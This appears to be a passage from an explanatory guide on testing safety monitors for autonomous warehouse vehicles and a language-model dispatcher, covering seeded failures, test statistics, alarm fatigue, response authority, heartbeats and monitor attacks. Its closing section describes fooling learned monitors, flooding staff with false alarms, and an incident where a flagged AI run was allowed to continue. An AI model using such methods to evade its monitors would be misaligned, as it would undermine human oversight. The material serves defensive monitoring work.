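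Fault injection covers failures that have not happened yet. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends an interface through which testers can alter sensor readings, inject software faults or override the control software. In the warehouse, they might delay the network's output by half a second, replace its list of detected people with an empty one, or freeze the camera's picture. A frozen picture of an empty aisle looks safe, so the monitor has to detect that the picture stays the same while the wheels turn. Testers should time the response from the fault until the vehicle stands still, because a correct alarm can still come too late for the vehicle to brake in time.

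Where the fault enters also matters. Suppose the camera sends one stream of pictures to the detector and another to the monitor. If testers blur only the detector's stream, the monitor still gets clean pictures, whereas a dirty lens would affect both streams. Covering the lens with a smeared plastic film is a fairer test. According to the guidebook, injected faults may not capture the complexity of real surroundings. Testers can use them to show that a monitor responds to a particular fault, but not to estimate what proportion of real failures it will catch.

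Seeding means mixing known failures into normal work without telling the observer which cases they are. Airports test baggage screeners this way. A system called threat image projection adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of 1 to 4 per cent of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reports them. It then immediately identifies the item as artificial, and the screener inspects the bag again without the added image.

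Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at a European airport took over four years. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. This held only if the tests were hard enough that screeners caught fewer than 90 per cent on average. The airport put tests in 2.9 per cent of bags, so a screener had to inspect about 3,450 bags to complete 100 tests. A reliability of 0.9, which is advisable when a score affects someone's job, would take about 390 tests per screener, according to a standard formula that fitted the airport's data.

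The scores also predicted how well screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. This is reassuring, because in an earlier study screeners had judged about a third of the artificial images unrealistic. Unrealistic seeds are still a risk, because if a warehouse reviewer can recognise a seeded clip by its picture quality, the score will be too high.

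Covert tests can mislead too. In 2015, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, judged earlier results from one of its covert-test programmes unreliable. According to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, the pass rates probably overstated how well screeners performed. The TSA hired a contractor to run independent validation tests. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found that the two TSA offices in charge of covert tests had not fully documented why they chose particular scenarios. Without those reasons, an outsider can hardly judge whether the tests resemble the real threats.

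Testers can seed a software monitor in the same way. For the monitor that checks the warehouse dispatcher, they could put rule-breaking commands in its normal queue, in the usual format, while other software keeps those commands from reaching any vehicle. They must also remove the seeds from the fleet's statistics, or the dispatcher will appear to fail more often than it does.

### Why 59 in a row

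Suppose the owner wants to be 95 per cent confident that the monitor misses fewer than 5 per cent of the detector's failures. A monitor that misses exactly 5 per cent has a 0.95^*n* chance of catching *n* failures in a row. The owner needs this chance to be at most 5 per cent, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4

and the monitor must catch 59 out of 59. This is a harsh test. A very good monitor that misses only 1 per cent of failures would still fail it 45 per cent of the time. A larger test can allow a miss or two and give the same confidence.

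| Misses allowed | Known failures needed | Chance that a monitor with a 1% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The owner must choose a row before starting. If testers begin with 59 failures and extend the test to 93 if they see one miss, the probability that a monitor that misses 5 per cent of failures will pass rises from 4.8 to 7.5 per cent.

The 59 failures must also come from the conditions in which the system fails in service. The learned monitor that missed 66 per cent of the detector's failures missed only 1 per cent of people in easy encounters. If testers staged all 59 failures in bright, open aisles, that monitor would have a 55 per cent chance of catching every one. In service, about eight of the detector's ten daily misses involve people who are partly hidden or in deep shadow, so about 48 of the 59 test cases should too. Testers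 should confirm that the detector misses the person in each staged case, because otherwise the case is not a failure. The failures should also be separate events, since 59 clips of one worker on one afternoon are much weaker evidence. An owner who wants the same assurance for padded coats alone needs 59 failures involving padded coats.

### When to test again

A pass applies to one version of the detector, one version of the monitor and one set of operating conditions. A retrained detector may fail in different cases, so testers need to collect failures from the new version.

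Testers can replay the old collection when the monitor changes. The Department of Defense guidebook advises keeping failure cases in the regression tests, which engineers rerun after each change to check that everything still works. Testers should hide some of these cases from the developers, as they do with the detector's tests.

New conditions can make a monitor less accurate even if its software stays the same. If the site installs brighter lamps, reflections from the floor might cause false alarms or hide people from the camera. Staff can quickly remeasure the false-alarm rate because they only have to review the alarms. If a monitor normally gives ten false alarms a day, chance alone will produce 20 or more on only about one day in 290. Measuring the miss rate takes much longer because it requires known failures. A steady number of false alarms does not show that the monitor still catches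 as many failures as before.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Lowering a monitor's alarm threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms. Suppose the owner has replaced the learned monitor with one that catches 95 per cent of the detector's misses and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of other encounters. The fleet has 10,000 encounters a day, and the detector misses ten people a day. The monitor catches 9.5 of those misses and gives about ten false alarms, so 9.5 of its 19.5 daily alarms, or 49 per cent, are real.

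Then the supplier improves the detector tenfold, to one miss a day. The monitor now raises 0.95 real alarms a day and still raises ten false ones. The fleet is much safer and the monitor works as well as before, but only 9 per cent of its alarms are real, so a supervisor who checks them will usually find nothing wrong.

The owner can respond by raising the threshold. The table compares three possible settings.

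| Threshold | Misses caught | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real, at 10 misses a day | Share that are real, at 1 miss a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 100 | 9% | 1% |
| Medium | 95% | 10 | 49% | 9% |
| High | 80% | 1 | 89% | 44% |

To choose a threshold, the owner can work out how many extra false alarms it takes to catch one more miss. With the old detector, moving from high to medium catches 1.5 more misses a day but adds nine false alarms, or six per extra miss caught. With the improved detector, the same move adds 60 false alarms per extra miss caught, and moving from medium to low adds 2,250. Whether 60 is too many depends on what an alarm does. Saving 60 unneeded clips does almost no harm, while 60 unneeded emergency stops might injure someone. One monitor can therefore use several thresholds, with a low one for saving a clip and a higher one for interrupting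 a person.

### What happens when most alarms need no action

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond slowly or not at all to alarms after many that needed no action. Hospitals have measured it more thoroughly than organizations in most other fields because bedside monitors record every alarm.

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, collected every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds in San Francisco for 31 days. Most of the more than 2.5 million alarms were silent messages, but each bed still produced 187 audible alarms a day. Specialists examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8 per cent were false. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93 per cent were for episodes too short to need treatment. The warehouse will also have true alarms that need no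 response, because a monitor may correctly report that the detector missed someone who was already walking away.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. In intensive care, 87 per cent of the alarms about patients' conditions needed no action, and on a general ward 99 per cent. The researchers also measured how long nurses took to check on a patient when a potentially critical alarm sounded while no staff were in the room. In intensive care, the median was 1.6 minutes if the patient had set off fewer than 30 unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours, 6.3 minutes after 30 to 79, and 16 minutes after 80 or more. On the ward the median barely changed, but the slowest quarter of responses took at least 18 minutes after fewer than 30 unnecessary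 alarms and at least 58 minutes after 80 or more.

The study found only an association and was too small to adjust for workload. A nurse with a very sick patient may be slow because she is busy. Ignoring an alarm can also be sensible. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) reports that nurses in a general children's unit did not respond to 67 per cent of alarms, often because they judged that the patient needed nothing further. The underlying study, *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit*, followed only nine nurses.

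But the habit can be fatal. Drew and colleagues recount a death in 2010 at a prestigious hospital, where several alarms for a low heart rate sounded before the patient's heart stopped. No staff on the unit remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. Some staff also switch alarms off. In a 2005 and 2006 survey of more than 1,300 hospital workers, cited in *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms*, 78 per cent said that nuisance alarms reduce trust and lead clinicians to disable alarms inappropriately. Nuisance alarms are still common. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026) gives a figure of about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, over 80 per cent of which need no action.

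A warehouse supervisor with 20 alarms a day gets far fewer than these nurses, so the hospital figures cannot be used to predict how soon the supervisor will stop responding. They show why the owner should count responses as well as alarms. If staff ignored 67 per cent of the monitor's alarms and could not tell which were real, a monitor that caught 95 per cent of misses would lead to action on only 31 per cent of them. The high threshold, which catches 80 per cent of misses, would lead to action on all of those it caught if staff responded to every alarm.

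Besides raising the threshold, designers can reduce the number of alarms by adding a short delay before each one sounds. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit, of which 87 per cent lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced most of the alarms, though someone would first have to establish that the brief ones were harmless. The same delay would be acceptable for a warning about a dusty lens, but not for a warning that a vehicle is about to hit someone.

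The owner should also keep a separate tally for each type of alarm. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise* reports that the accuracy of the six types in the San Francisco study ranged from 3.3 to 68.7 per cent. The most accurate type warned of ventricular fibrillation, a heart rhythm that kills within minutes, and anyone who muted all six because of the least accurate would have lost that warning too.

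### From a log entry to a withdrawn fleet

An alarm is useful only if someone has decided beforehand what should happen next. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, responses can range from an alert to a recovery manoeuvre or a safe shutdown. The guidebook deliberately leaves out organisational roles, so owners have to decide who may order each response. The warehouse might use this scheme.

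| Response | Example | Who may order it | Harm if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Save a clip when camera and scanner disagree | The monitor | Wasted storage and review time |
| Alert | Tell a supervisor that a vehicle is detecting people late | The monitor | Distraction, and less attention to the next alarm |
| Restrict | Limit a vehicle to half speed | The monitor or a supervisor | Late deliveries |
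| Switch to a fallback | Let the backup controller brake | The monitor, within limits that engineers have set | A load shifts, or someone walking behind bumps into the vehicle |
| Stop | Keep a vehicle parked until someone has inspected it | The monitor or anyone on the floor | A blocked aisle or fire exit |
| Withdraw the fleet | Park every vehicle that runs a faulty version | The shift manager or the safety engineer | Staff move the goods with forklifts, which have their own accidents |

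The language-model dispatcher needs a similar scheme. Restricting it could mean removing its permission to reroute vehicles near people, and its fallback could be the fixed table of safe routes.

A response should affect no more of the fleet than the fault does. If each of ten daily false alarms stops one vehicle for five minutes, the fleet loses 50 minutes out of 1,000 vehicle-hours. If each alarm stops all 50 vehicles, the fleet loses nearly 42 vehicle-hours, and managers will soon want to switch the monitor off. Corrupted memory in one vehicle is a reason to park that vehicle. If two vehicles with the same software fail in the same way on the same day, the software may be at fault, and the manager should withdraw every vehicle that runs it.

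The owner should write down such criteria before an incident, because people under pressure find reasons to carry on. OpenAI's staff, for example, let a flagged run continue before the attack on Hugging Face. Restarting should require more authority than stopping. Any worker should be able to stop a vehicle, but only someone who has found the cause, or ruled out dangerous causes, should restart it.

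Stopping is not always safe. A vehicle can usually stop, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and switching off a ventilator may kill the patient. For systems that cannot safely stop, the designer has to provide a fallback that keeps working, and a false alarm that triggers it may be as dangerous as a missed fault.

### When the monitor stops working

If the monitor crashes, it raises no alarms, and the supervisor's screen may look the same as when nothing is wrong. The usual protection is a heartbeat, a short message that the monitor sends at fixed intervals. The warehouse's monitor could send one every 0.1 seconds, and the vehicle could treat three missing messages in a row as a loss of monitoring. At 2 metres a second, the vehicle travels 0.6 metres in those 0.3 seconds, which the designer must add to the stopping distance. A shorter limit would reduce this distance but cause needless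 stops whenever a message arrived late.

A heartbeat can mislead if a separate part of the program sends it, because that part may keep running after the part that checks pictures has frozen. Each message should include the number and time of the last picture the monitor judged. The central computer also needs a list of the vehicles that should be reporting. Otherwise, a vehicle whose radio has failed disappears from the screen, leaving only the other 49, which all appear to be working.

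The designer must then define what the system does without its monitor. If a vehicle loses the learned monitor but the laser distance check still works, it could continue at half speed to the nearest charger. If it loses the distance check, it should stop.

The bedside monitors that Drew and colleagues studied signal when they cannot check the heart rhythm. Interference in the heart signal first produces a silent text message. If the interference continues, the device suspends all detection of abnormal rhythms, including lethal ones, and sounds a continuous foghorn tone that hospital staff cannot reconfigure. The distinct tone is a good choice because a nurse must not assume the heart rhythm is normal when the monitor has stopped checking it, but it also adds another sound to a noisy unit.

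An unusual lack of alarms can also reveal a fault. A monitor that averages 19.5 alarms a day has about a 3 in 1 billion chance of a day with none, so a silent day almost certainly means something has broken. With the improved detector and the high threshold, the average is 1.8 alarms a day, and about one day in six will be silent by chance. As the system improves, a silent day becomes weaker evidence of a fault, so seeded failures become more useful. One seeded failure per shift can test the monitor, the radio link, the supervisor's screen and the supervisor.

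### Attacks on monitors

An attacker may try to fool the monitor along with the system it checks, interrupt its messages, or set off so many false alarms that staff turn it off. Learned monitors are especially vulnerable because attackers can use software to search for inputs that they misjudge.

Porter and colleagues assume that a determined adversary will eventually get a copy of a military system's network and find inputs that defeat it. Updating the network may not stop the attack and may make the network worse at its main job, so the owner has to retest its performance at that job after every change. The attacker doesn't have to do this and can adapt faster. Porter and colleagues therefore propose a separate layer that detects attacks and that the owner can update without altering the certified network. This layer is vulnerable too, so they want testers to spend less effort listing its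 weaknesses and more comparing how long an adversary needs to defeat it with how long the owner needs to renew it.

Suppose an attacker needs 30 days after each release to get past the defence. If the owner renews it every 90 days, the attacker has a working attack for 60 days out of every 90. If the owner renews it every 25 days, the attack is never ready in time. This assumes that an attack on the old version fails against the new one, which Porter and colleagues want testers to check directly. They also want testers to measure how well the defence detects known attacks.

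The attacker's time is the least reliable figure in the comparison because the owner can only estimate it from how long hired testers take. A real attacker may be better funded or may keep a success secret, so the owner should allow a wide margin.

Some people can learn to defeat a system without having a copy of its software. Porter and colleagues describe OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. In 2018, professional players worked out its strategy and how to beat it within a single game. A retrained version defeated the world champions the next year, but when OpenAI opened it to the public for a few days, some players learned to beat it consistently. A monitor that passes its first test may likewise fail once people have had time to study how it responds.

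### An acceptance checklist

Before relying on a monitor, the owner should be able to confirm each of these points.

- The monitor caught 59 known failures out of 59, or passed a larger test whose size and permitted misses the testers fixed in advance.
- The system really failed in every test case, and the cases match its failures in service.
- Testers injected sensor and software faults and timed the response until the system reached a safe state.
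- The owner has calculated the number of false alarms a day and the share of alarms that are real, both now and after the next planned improvement.
- Someone records how often staff respond to alarms and tests them with seeded failures.
- Each response has a named person or program that may order it, and a rule for restarting.
- The system enters a defined state within a set time when the heartbeat stops, and testers have cut the heartbeat to check.
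- The owner has compared the time needed to defeat the monitor's defences with the time needed to renew them.
- Any change to the system, the monitor or the operating conditions triggers a new test.
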